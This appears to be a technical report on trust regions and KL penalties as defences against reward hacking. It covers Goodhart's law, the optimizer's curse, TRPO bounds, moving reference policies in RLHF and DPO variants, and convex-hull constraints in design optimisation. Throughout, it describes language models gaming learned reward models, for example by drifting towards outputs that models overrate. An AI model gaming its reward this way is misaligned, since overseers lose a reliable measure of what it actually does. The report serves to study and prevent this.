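# Trust regions as a defence against reward hacking: how to set one up and what it guarantees

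## Background: proxies, feasible sets and trust regions

A trust region limits how far an optimisation procedure may move from a given point. People use one when the function they maximise is only a proxy for what they want, and they trust it more near that point than farther away. The idea comes from numerical optimisation and is many decades old. Engineers who design with learned models now use it too, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, its main purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which the proxy's score rises while the real outcome gets worse.

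*Constructing Goodhart* works through an old story about Soviet nail factories that illustrates most of the terms used here. Planners wanted nails of high economic value but judged factories by the number of nails, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Economic value is the *true objective*, the quantity the planners want to be high. A true objective is often difficult or impossible to measure at every point. Nail count is the *proxy*, the function that is easier to measure and that the optimiser is given instead. A proxy can be a formula or a model learned from data, called a *reward model* if it has learned to score behaviour. The *feasible set* contains the points that are allowed or physically meaningful, which here are the moulds that the machines can hold and the steel can fill. Some of its limits are *unrelaxable constraints*, which must hold for the objective's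 value to mean anything. For example, a mould of negative width produces no nails, even if a formula returns a number for it. The *reference point* is the design from which the factory measures distance, and today's mould is a natural choice. The *trust region* is the set of moulds within a stated distance of the reference point, and that distance is the *radius*. In symbols, f(x) is the true objective at a point x, g(x) is the proxy, x₀ is the reference point and Δ is the radius. The optimiser maximises g(x) over the feasible points whose distance from x₀ is at most Δ.

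Commenters on the essay suggest a geometric version. Let a be the number of nails and b their size, each on a suitable scale. Value is a + b, and the supply of steel limits the factory to a² + b² ≤ 2. The best mould has a = b = 1 and a value of 2. An optimiser that maximises only a moves from there to a = √2, b = 0, where the value is 1.41. In this report, *reward hacking* means that optimisation raises the proxy score while the true objective falls below its value at the reference point, as happens here. If the factory had started from a = b = 0, the same optimiser would have reached the same mould but raised the value from 0 to 1.41. That would not be reward hacking, although the value would still be well below the maximum of 2.

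If we now put a trust region of radius Δ around the best mould, the proxy is as wrong as before and the optimiser still moves in the wrong direction, but it loses only Δ²/2, which is 0.005 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.125 at a radius of 0.5. The loss is small because the trust region keeps the factory close to the best mould.

That calculation assumes an *anchored region*, whose centre stays fixed. A *step limit* is a trust region centred on the latest iterate, so it moves with every step. Under a step limit of 0.1, the factory can go from its best mould to a = √2 in twelve steps and incur the full loss of 0.59. Numerical optimisers guard against this drift with a *ratio test*. They divide the actual gain at a trial point by the gain the proxy predicted, and use the result to accept or reject the step and to resize the region. On the factory's first step, the proxy predicts a gain of 0.068 but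 the value falls by 0.005, so the ratio is negative and the optimiser rejects the step.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

The flaw in nail count is easy to foresee, but many proxies have less visible errors, which fall in both directions and may average out to zero. Optimisation is still misled by these errors, because choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. Suppose that three options are all truly worth zero, and that the estimate of each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85. With thirty options it averages around 2, according to figures that the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from a standard AI textbook. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

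Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

A general formula appears in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. When the candidates face a fresh test set, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

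(1 − h²) σ κ_K

where K is the number of candidates, κ_K the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (0.85 for three), σ the spread of the measured gains, and h² the fraction of a candidate's measured lead that is real. A stronger optimiser examines more candidates, which raises κ_K. A noisier proxy has a lower h². Even a single candidate can mislead. Take a change whose true effect is −e, measure it with noise of standard deviation e, and accept it only if it seems to help. The accepted changes carry an average error of about 1.53e, so a change that costs e looks like a gain of about half that size.

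Maximising a proxy hard is still the best policy when the proxy equals the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. As *Constructing Goodhart* points out, the top candidate's score may be inflated, but that candidate tends to be high on the true objective too. The policy can fail when the errors differ in size. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by almost 20 either way, and the highest is 60. Whoever picks the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result, that the effect of over-optimising the proxy depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Depending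 on that tail, over-optimising is either useless for the true objective or harmful to it, and long tails make harm more likely.

A learned proxy's errors tend to be largest where data are thin, but a proxy can go badly wrong even with unlimited, noiseless data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with one variable t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a line through the origin to data spread evenly over the range. If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 and has height 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003, so it looks excellent on any ordinary test. But nearly all of its error is in the last hundredth of the range, which contains its maximum at t = 1, where it predicts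 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. A search confined to within 0.4 of t = 0.5 would have picked t = 0.9, where the line predicts 0.896 and the true outcome is 0.909.

Bastani and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but they argue that problems with many variables leave far more room for such pockets. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method, which uses fitted models both to choose an assignment and to evaluate it, estimated employment gains of around 60%. Training separate models on separate halves of the data does not fix this, because the error is a systematic bias that both models can share.

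Language models have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high reward-model score correlates with real quality early in training, until strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. On such outputs, superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

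### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

All of this falls under Goodhart's law, which is named after Charles Goodhart. He remarked in 1975, writing about monetary economics, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

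*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart arises from any imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, as with the three worthless options. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. A trust region is mainly a defence against the extremal kind. The regressional kind remains inside the region, where the highest-scoring candidate's score is still likely to be too high.

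*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action or output in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the pair unhackable, because cleaning one room then never scores higher than cleaning two.

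Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy the same way. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Two linear functions whose gradients point in different directions will rank some pair of points differently in any ball, however small, so shrinking a trust region will not in general make a proxy unhackable. It can limit the loss that results from the disagreement, which is why this report defines reward hacking by a loss relative to the reference point.

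True reward can fall suddenly. In some experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, it first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

### Distance between policies

For moulds, ordinary distance will do. Policies are probability distributions, and when the optimiser works on a policy the reference point is a *reference policy*, written π₀. Two measures of the distance from π₀ to a new policy π recur in the literature. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log of the probability ratio, taken under the new distribution:

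KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the probability ratio under the reference distribution:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]²

Both sums run over the possible outputs y. Take a policy with two outputs, an ordinary one and an odd one. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms,

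KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

χ² = 0.9 (0.556 − 1)² + 0.1 (5 − 1)² ≈ 1.78

If the odd output is rarer, with a reference probability of 0.01, and the new policy still gives each output a probability of 0.5, KL roughly triples to 1.61 and chi-squared rises almost fourteenfold to 24.25. The choice between them therefore matters most for outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. A reward model trained on that policy's outputs has few examples of these in its training data.

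### What the limit stands in for

A limit on distance can do quite different jobs, depending on what the designer knows about the feasible set.

Sometimes the designer can write down the feasible set. The amount of steel the factory has is known, so it is sensible to impose that limit directly and add a trust region as a further constraint. *Recent advances in trust region algorithms* (Yuan, 2015) gives a general formulation with both a feasible set and a ball of given radius as separate restrictions on the same step.

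In design with learned models, the feasible set is often known only through samples. Engineers have examples of workable designs, but no formula for the set's boundary. They therefore draw a region around the samples to replace the missing constraint and keep the optimiser away from points where the proxy's values may be meaningless.

A proxy can also be wrong at points that are clearly feasible. The factory can build every mould between a = b = 1 and a = √2, and each produces real nails. Knowing the feasible set perfectly would not have prevented any of these nails from being too small. Only a better proxy or a limit on distance from the reference point would help here.

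### Two traditions

Trust-region methods in numerical optimisation began with Levenberg, whose work Morrison and Marquardt independently rediscovered. As Yuan recounts, Levenberg's method restricted the length of each step in least-squares fitting because the local equations could otherwise produce a step that was far too long. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) gives the current basic form. At every iteration the algorithm builds an approximation around the current point, optimises it within the radius, evaluates the true function at the trial point and applies the ratio test. The standard theory assumes that the approximation matches the true function in value and slope at the centre. The approximation is therefore good within a small enough region, and an algorithm that keeps shrinking the region after failed steps will eventually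 find a step that succeeds. Under some further conditions the iterates approach a *stationary point*, from which no small allowed move improves the objective to first order.

Machine learning took over the limit, usually without the check. In the standard way of training a language model on human preferences, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then maximise

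E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The reference policy π₀ is typically the model as it stood before this stage, when it had learned only to imitate good answers. The weight τ sets the strength of the pull towards π₀, so the penalty acts as a soft anchored region with no stated radius. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also restricts each update relative to the previous policy, which is a step limit. Neither device compares the predicted gain with an actual one. Nor does anything ensure that the reward model has the right slope at the reference policy. The nail count has the wrong slope at the best mould, and there a smaller radius reduces the loss without ever making the proxy right.

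Such a limit therefore raises two questions. Does it stop exploitation, or only slow it down and cap the harm? And does a procedure that adjusts the radius based on test results still converge to a stationary point of the true objective when measurements of that objective are noisy, or fail at some of the points it tries?

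## Choosing the reference point, and whether it may move

The nail factory started from its best mould, so staying close to the start was bound to help. Most optimisers start from a point that is only acceptable, and staying there would prevent them from finding a better one. Whoever sets up a trust region must therefore choose its centre and decide whether that centre may move as the optimiser does. An example with one variable shows how much these choices matter.

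### The same proxy under different limits

Let the true objective be f(x) = 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2 with a value of 4. The feasible set runs from 0 to 3. The optimiser maximises the proxy g(x) = 2x, may search anywhere from 0 to 6, and starts at x = 1, where f = 3. Both f and g have slope 2 there, so the proxy predicts the true gain from a small move almost exactly.

| Limit on the search | End point | Proxy | True objective |
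|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | −12 |
| Steps of at most 0.5, unchecked | 6 | 12 | −12 |
| Feasible set only | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Anchored region, radius 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Anchored region, radius 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Anchored region, radius 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The step limit does not change where the search ends. After two steps the optimiser is at the peak, after four it is back to a true value of 3, and the fifth takes it out of the feasible set. It reaches 6 after ten steps, all within the limit. With steps of 0.05 it would take a hundred steps to reach the same point. A step limit gives someone time to measure f and stop the search, and the ratio test automates that check, but without measurements the limit only delays the same result.

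Restricting the search to the feasible set keeps it away from points where f, the true objective, may have no meaning. The search still ends at x = 3, where the proxy has tripled but f is the same as at the start. This is not reward hacking as defined here, because f has not fallen below its starting value.

An anchored region of radius Δ takes the optimiser to 1 + Δ, where the true objective is 3 + 2Δ − Δ². The proxy predicts a gain of 2Δ, so the true gain falls short of the prediction by Δ². The true objective therefore improves for any radius below 2 and worsens for any radius above it. A radius of 1 reaches the peak exactly, but somebody who did not know f could choose it only by luck. The advantage of anchoring is that the loss depends on the radius and not on how long the optimiser runs.

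The position of the centre also matters, and a point with a higher value of f can be a worse centre if the proxy has the wrong slope there. Suppose the user measured f at x = 2.5, found 3.75, and chose that point as the reference because it beats the 3 at x = 1. With a radius of 0.5, the optimiser then moves to x = 3 and f falls by 0.75. With the same radius around x = 1, it moves to x = 1.5 and f rises by 0.75.

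A reference point therefore needs an acceptable true value and a proxy that is accurate nearby. In language-model training, the starting model often has both. Its developers know roughly how it behaves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a procedure in which the starting model also writes the answers that are compared to train the reward model, so the reward model's data are densest around the reference policy.

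### What the TRPO bound covers

The best-known guarantee for step limits in reinforcement learning comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Their method, TRPO, centres the region on the latest policy. It rests on a lower bound for the performance of a new policy π̃, given data from the old policy π:

η(π̃) ≥ L_π(π̃) − C · max_s KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̃(·|s)), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

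The terms have the following meanings.

- η is the expected return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.
- A_π(s, a), the advantage, is the extra return that the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, compared with following π throughout. The constant ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.
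- L_π(π̃) is the surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return that relies on the old policy's experience. It equals η(π) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π̃(a|s) A_π(s, a), where ρ_π(s) is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits state s.
- The last term is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most. Here the average runs over the old policy's actions, the reverse of the convention in the previous section.

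The surrogate would give the new policy's return exactly if it used that policy's visit frequencies instead of ρ_π. The error arises because the new policy visits different states, and the old data contain too few of some and too many of others. At π̃ = π the surrogate has the correct value and slope, so its error is of second order. Schulman and colleagues first prove a version in which the penalty is proportional to the square of the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), which is the same form as the Δ² shortfall in the example.

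At π̃ = π the right-hand side equals η(π), so its maximum over all policies is at least η(π). An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side in every round therefore never reduces the return, provided that it knows the advantages exactly. However, the penalty makes the steps very short. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 in a single state subtracts about 4 from the guaranteed return. The practical algorithm therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ. It no longer guarantees steady improvement, although Schulman and colleagues found that returns still tended to rise steadily on simulated locomotion and Atari games. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that limiting the average KL still bounds the loss per step by an amount that depends on δ. This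 bound applies to each step separately, so a hundred steps could in the worst case lose a hundred times as much.

All of this applies to the return under whatever reward the algorithm receives. Schulman and colleagues call η "the true objective", which caused no problem in their experiments because the reward was given. If the reward comes from a learned model, η is the proxy's return, and the theorem guarantees that this return will not fall. The search with steps of 0.5 satisfies such a guarantee, since the proxy rises from 2 to 12 without ever falling.

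A special case makes the gap plainer. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models, which receive one reward R(y) for a complete answer of at most T tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). Their bound on the improvement over the policy μ that generated the samples is

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′_μ(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

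where J is the expected reward, L′_μ the corresponding surrogate for the gain, ξ the largest absolute reward, and D the largest total variation distance between the policies' next-token probabilities. If we treat the whole answer as one action, then T = 1 and the penalty disappears. The original bound behaves the same way at γ = 0. With no later states to misjudge, the theory requires no trust region at all, yet the reward model's mistakes are exactly as large as before.

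The centre in this version is the policy that produced the samples. Qi and colleagues point out that this policy can differ from the latest one even when the weights are identical, because the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities. PPO's clipping roughly approximates the same limit. The sampling policy is the right centre for sampling error, but for errors in the reward model, the relevant distance is from the outputs it was trained on, which usually came from an older policy.

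### How drift adds up

Many training procedures fall between the two extremes. They keep the reference policy fixed for a while, move it to the current policy, and repeat. A short calculation shows how this affects the total distance.

The penalised objective from the previous section, E[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀), has an exact solution when the policy can take any form. Each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ). If we make that solution the new reference and solve again, the exponential factor enters a second time. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

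π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/τ)

which is what a fixed reference would give with the weight τ/k. Ten rounds of a strict penalty therefore end in the same place as one round of a penalty ten times weaker.

The earlier policy gives an ordinary output probability 0.9 and an odd one 0.1. Suppose the reward model scores the odd output one point higher and τ = 1. With a fixed reference, the odd output's probability rises to 0.23 and stays there. If the reference moves to the new policy after every round, the probability rises from 0.23 to 0.45, 0.69, 0.86 and then 0.94 over the next four rounds. The KL divergence from the current reference is at most 0.12 in each round, and the five divergences add up to 0.42, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 1.96. Anyone who monitored only the distance to the current reference would miss most of the movement. If people would in fact rate the odd output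 lower, the fixed reference limits the damage to 13 extra odd outputs in a hundred, compared with 84 for the moving one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, calls the resulting symptom "reference drift". The reward rises steadily and the run looks like a success, while the KL divergence from the frozen reference keeps climbing and the score on a held-out test falls, typically over steps 100 to 300. Here the reference is fixed but the penalty is too weak to hold the policy, which by the calculation above is the same fault in another form. The collection recommends keeping the base model as the reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. According to the collection, refreshing the reference about every hundred steps is safe only with an algorithm designed for a moving reference.

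### Why people move the reference anyway

A fixed reference also limits genuine improvement. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts. Under the exact solution, that answer becomes as likely as all others together only if its reward exceeds theirs by 13.8τ. If its lead is only τ, it reaches that probability in fourteen rounds with a moving reference, but never with a fixed one. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives this limit as a reason for updating the reference between stages of training. Late in its curriculum, the preferred answers have almost no probability under the original model, and the divergence needed to learn them becomes arbitrarily large.

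Weakening the penalty leads to the same destination as moving the reference point, but training can be much slower to get there. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's *coverage* by the average number of samples needed to obtain a best answer, and construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six. Plain policy-gradient training then raises the average reward while making the best answer exponentially rare. Once the model almost never produces that answer, training has almost nothing to learn from and can need exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. Its weight must shrink in proportion to ε for the policy to come within ε of the best reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

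Resetting the reference to the latest policy each round allows a strong penalty throughout while keeping the best answer within reach as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues prove that this reaches the maximum reward efficiently for a simplified class of policies built on fixed features. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a matching result from reasoning experiments, in which runs that reset their reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps reached a higher ceiling than a run that never did. Using a checkpoint at peak performance as the first reference also led to a much higher final ceiling than using one that had already deteriorated.

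Huang and colleagues take the reward as given, though, and their theorems apply to a proxy only in the sense that TRPO's does. Maximising the reward is the aim when it reliably checks a mathematical answer, but when it is the proxy g(x) = 2x, a more efficient method only reaches x = 6 sooner.

### TR-DPO and its variants

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested moving references directly in a setting prone to over-optimisation. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

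−log S( τ log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − τ log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π_ref is the reference policy. The loss falls as the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. They also used two relatives of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) weights losses more heavily than gains. The versions with a moving reference are TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

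The reference moves in one of two ways. A *soft update* blends the policy's parameters into the reference at every training step, with weight α for the policy and 1 − α for the old reference. A *hard update* copies the whole policy into the reference after a set number of steps.

Moving the reference is meant to address a problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and so raises the probability of answers outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this becomes hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference. Copying the policy into the reference resets both log ratios to zero and restores the curvature. In a toy problem with a tiny network and one preference pair, run with 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, and their moving-reference versions reduced that shift.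 KTO showed no such shift even with a fixed reference.

The larger experiments used Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts, and Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for general instructions. GPT-4 did the judging. The clearest gains came from the Llama 3 base model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports how often a model's answers win a comparison, here with a correction for length:

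| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update (α = 0.8) | Hard update (every 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The fixed-reference figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so the fixed and moving references were not compared in the same set of runs. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, moving the reference improved DPO by only about three points. On Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO with a soft update (α = 0.6) lost to ordinary DPO on both tasks, while TR-DPO with a hard update every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO on both.

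Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with various penalty weights, measured the KL divergence from the starting model, and had GPT-4 rate qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness. Near the starting model, models trained with fixed and moving references scored similarly. Farther away, those with a fixed reference deteriorated first, while those with a moving reference reached a higher peak. Distance from the starting model is therefore an imperfect measure of harm, and how a policy covers that distance also matters. A moving reference must do more than weaken the penalty, because otherwise the scores at equal distance would have been the same.

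A moving reference also constrains the model less at the same penalty weight. In one comparison, TR-DPO needed a weight of 0.03 to reach the same distance as DPO with a weight of 0.01. The dialogue data contain 160,800 pairs, or about 1,256 steps in batches of 128, so a hard update every 512 steps moves the reference twice and divides training into three phases. The calculation above would therefore predict a factor of three, which matches the ratio of the two weights. The match is probably partly luck, since training stops well before reaching the exact solution.

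On the Reddit task, the successful setting of an update every 512 steps moves the reference only once, about nine-tenths of the way through training. Faster movement often did harm. When the reference moved every 64 steps on the dialogue task, TR-DPO won 29.6% of comparisons with DPO and lost 51.0%, and TR-KTO lost 88.0% to KTO. On the Reddit task, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO with α = 0.8 lost 75.4%. Soft updates with α = 0.9 and hard updates more often than every 16 steps made training unstable. Yet on Llama 3, moving every 32 steps worked best for DPO and IPO, so these results don't provide a rule for choosing the interval. The soft updates are also puzzling. If they occur at every step, a weight of 0.6 leaves the reference less than one step behind the policy on average, which should be far more permissive than the hard updates that failed.

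Other comparisons also mostly favour a moving reference point. *ADPO* (2025) found that a moving one did better by 5 to 11% in three of four scenarios with noisy preferences, while a fixed one did slightly better when the test data differed from the training data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites better results with a moving reference point for another method, M-DPO.

None of this establishes whether the reference point can move without allowing reward hacking. TR-DPO never collects new labels, so it has no more information about what people want at the last reference point than at the first. GPT-4's judgement is also a proxy, and a policy could drift towards answers that GPT-4 overrates.

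### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

The example with 2x went wrong because the proxy stayed the same while the centre moved. Suppose the user instead measures the slope of f at each new centre and rebuilds the proxy from it. At x = 1.5 the slope is 1, so the optimiser takes another step. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the new proxy is flat and the search stops at the peak. For language models, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model before optimising again.

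Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter model, answered 1,000 instructions. The larger reward model compared the answers, a much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Simulating the labellers let the researchers track the "true" reward throughout, which would be too expensive with people.

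Over-optimisation declined from round to round as the reward models improved. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest round's comparisons or a sample of them all. But the gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design.

They also varied each round's starting policy, which served as the centre of the KL penalty too. Returning to the original model each time was robust but limited how far the policy could move. Starting from the latest policy, or from a blend of it and its predecessor, often failed to recover when an early round had over-optimised. Better labels correct the reward model but do not remove habits the policy has already acquired, and moving the centre means that the next round's penalty is measured from a policy that already has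 them. The models were small and the penalty was very weak, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The experiment does show that the reward model can be updated while the centre stays fixed.

### Conditions for moving the centre

A policy should pass a direct test of the true objective before it becomes the new centre. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) studies policies that learn from recorded data and then continue learning by interacting with their environment. It moves the reference only to the policy with the best evaluation so far. When evaluation is not allowed, it uses a recent policy at fixed intervals instead. The interval is 1,000 steps in most environments, and 10,000 in some where the recorded data are so narrow that the policy easily gets into unfamiliar situations. This fallback assumes that a long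 enough interval almost certainly brings improvement, which is reasonable when the reward is the real goal but is violated by reward hacking. Picking the best of many checkpoints also brings back the optimiser's curse, so the winner needs a second test on fresh data before it becomes the centre.

Moving the region requires both a good test result and a proxy that is accurate around the new centre. The point x = 2.5 showed that a good test result is not enough by itself. Checking a reward model's accuracy around the new centre requires new labels on answers that the new policy gives, with enough variety to reveal whether the model ranks small changes correctly. If there is no budget for new labels, the region should stay at the old centre, because the evidence for the proxy comes from there.

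Even when both conditions are met, the original reference is worth keeping, along with a record of the distance to it. A limit on each step can then be combined with a fixed limit around the original reference. In the example, steps of 0.5 inside a fixed region of radius 1 stop at x = 2 after two moves, however long the optimiser runs. The step limit keeps each update close to the data it relies on, and the outer radius caps the total drift until somebody has measured enough of f to justify a larger radius.

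## Drawing the region from past data when a design is optimised

The trust regions so far had a single centre and a radius. An engineer who optimises a design with a learned model usually starts instead from a table of past designs and their measured results. The region therefore has to follow the shape of the data, and the engineer adds it to the optimisation program as extra constraints on the design.

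Without these constraints, the program tends to end at an extreme of the range it is allowed to search. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, give an example from winemaking. They fitted a neural network to predict critics' scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. In the data, more acidic wines have a lower pH, as expected from chemistry, but the highest-scoring wine broke this pattern completely. Such a wine probably can't be made, and even if it could, the training data contain nothing like it, so there is no reason to believe its predicted score.

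### From a box to a convex hull

The simplest region is a box, which keeps each variable between its lowest and highest recorded values. Suppose the nail factory has made four moulds, with lengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm and thicknesses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 mm respectively. The box allows a nail 8 cm long and 1 mm thick, although no mould has combined those two values and such a nail would bend at the first blow. If the proxy is length in centimetres minus twice the thickness in millimetres, this nail scores 6, the highest score in the box. The best of the four real moulds, 6 cm by 2 mm, scores 2.

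The *convex hull* is the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. Here it is a parallelogram with the four moulds at its corners, and it covers a third of the box. A design x lies in the hull of past designs x₁ to x_N if there are weights λ₁ to λ_N such that

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0

Equal weights on the shortest and longest moulds give a nail of 5 cm by 2.5 mm, which the hull allows. No weights give 8 cm by 1 mm, because a length of 8 cm requires all the weight on the longest mould, which is 4 mm thick. These constraints are linear, so standard optimisation software can handle them. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this form because the work of listing the hull's faces grows exponentially with the data, whereas the weights add only one variable per past design.

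The same proxy, restricted to the hull, is highest at the existing mould of 6 cm by 2 mm. A linear function over a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is a past design. Optimising over a hull can therefore produce a new design only if the proxy is curved or other constraints cut into the hull.

An engine-design study clearly showed the difference between box and hull. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, replaced a slow engine simulation with a neural network. The network used the fuel injected, the engine speed and the compression ratio to predict torque and emissions of nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide for each second of a drive. It was trained on data from 64 trips of 25 minutes each. The researchers then searched for the engine and driving pattern that would complete a given trip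 with the lowest emissions. An early version of their program returned an engine with negative emissions.

With box limits, the program moved to combinations of fuel and engine speed that lay within the recorded ranges but had no data near them, and some of the predicted emissions were still negative. With a hull constraint, the solutions looked like the recorded trips. Requiring emissions of at least zero would have removed the negative values but would not have corrected the network's error, so the program could still have chosen a point where the network wrongly predicted almost no emissions. Many proxies have no physical minimum, so this kind of error would not show up as an impossible value.

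### Gaps in the data and margins around them

A hull can include designs unlike any in the data. If a factory has made only small tacks and large spikes, the hull includes every size in between, even though the factory has never made them. Maragno and colleagues therefore sort the data into clusters and require the design to lie in the hull of one cluster. Each cluster k has a switch u_k that is either 0 or 1, and exactly one switch equals 1. The weights of the designs in cluster k must add up to u_k, so all the weight falls within a single cluster.

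A hull can also be too small, since a good model does not become useless just beyond the outermost data point. The *enlarged hull* allows a design to miss the hull by a small shift s:

x + s = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, ‖s‖ ≤ ε

with the same conditions on the weights. The margin ε plays the part of a radius, measured from the nearest point of the hull.

Maragno and colleagues tried these regions on food aid for Syria. The task was to find the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs and has a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula based on experts' suggestions gave the true palatability of 121,589 simulated baskets made from 25 foods, so the researchers could check every prediction. They compared several kinds of learned model. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.006 in validation but 0.250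 on the baskets that the program chose, which is a typical error of half the scale. A hull constraint reduced the error on chosen baskets to 0.017. A neural network's error was 0.001 in validation, 0.055 on the chosen baskets without the constraint and 0.001 with it.

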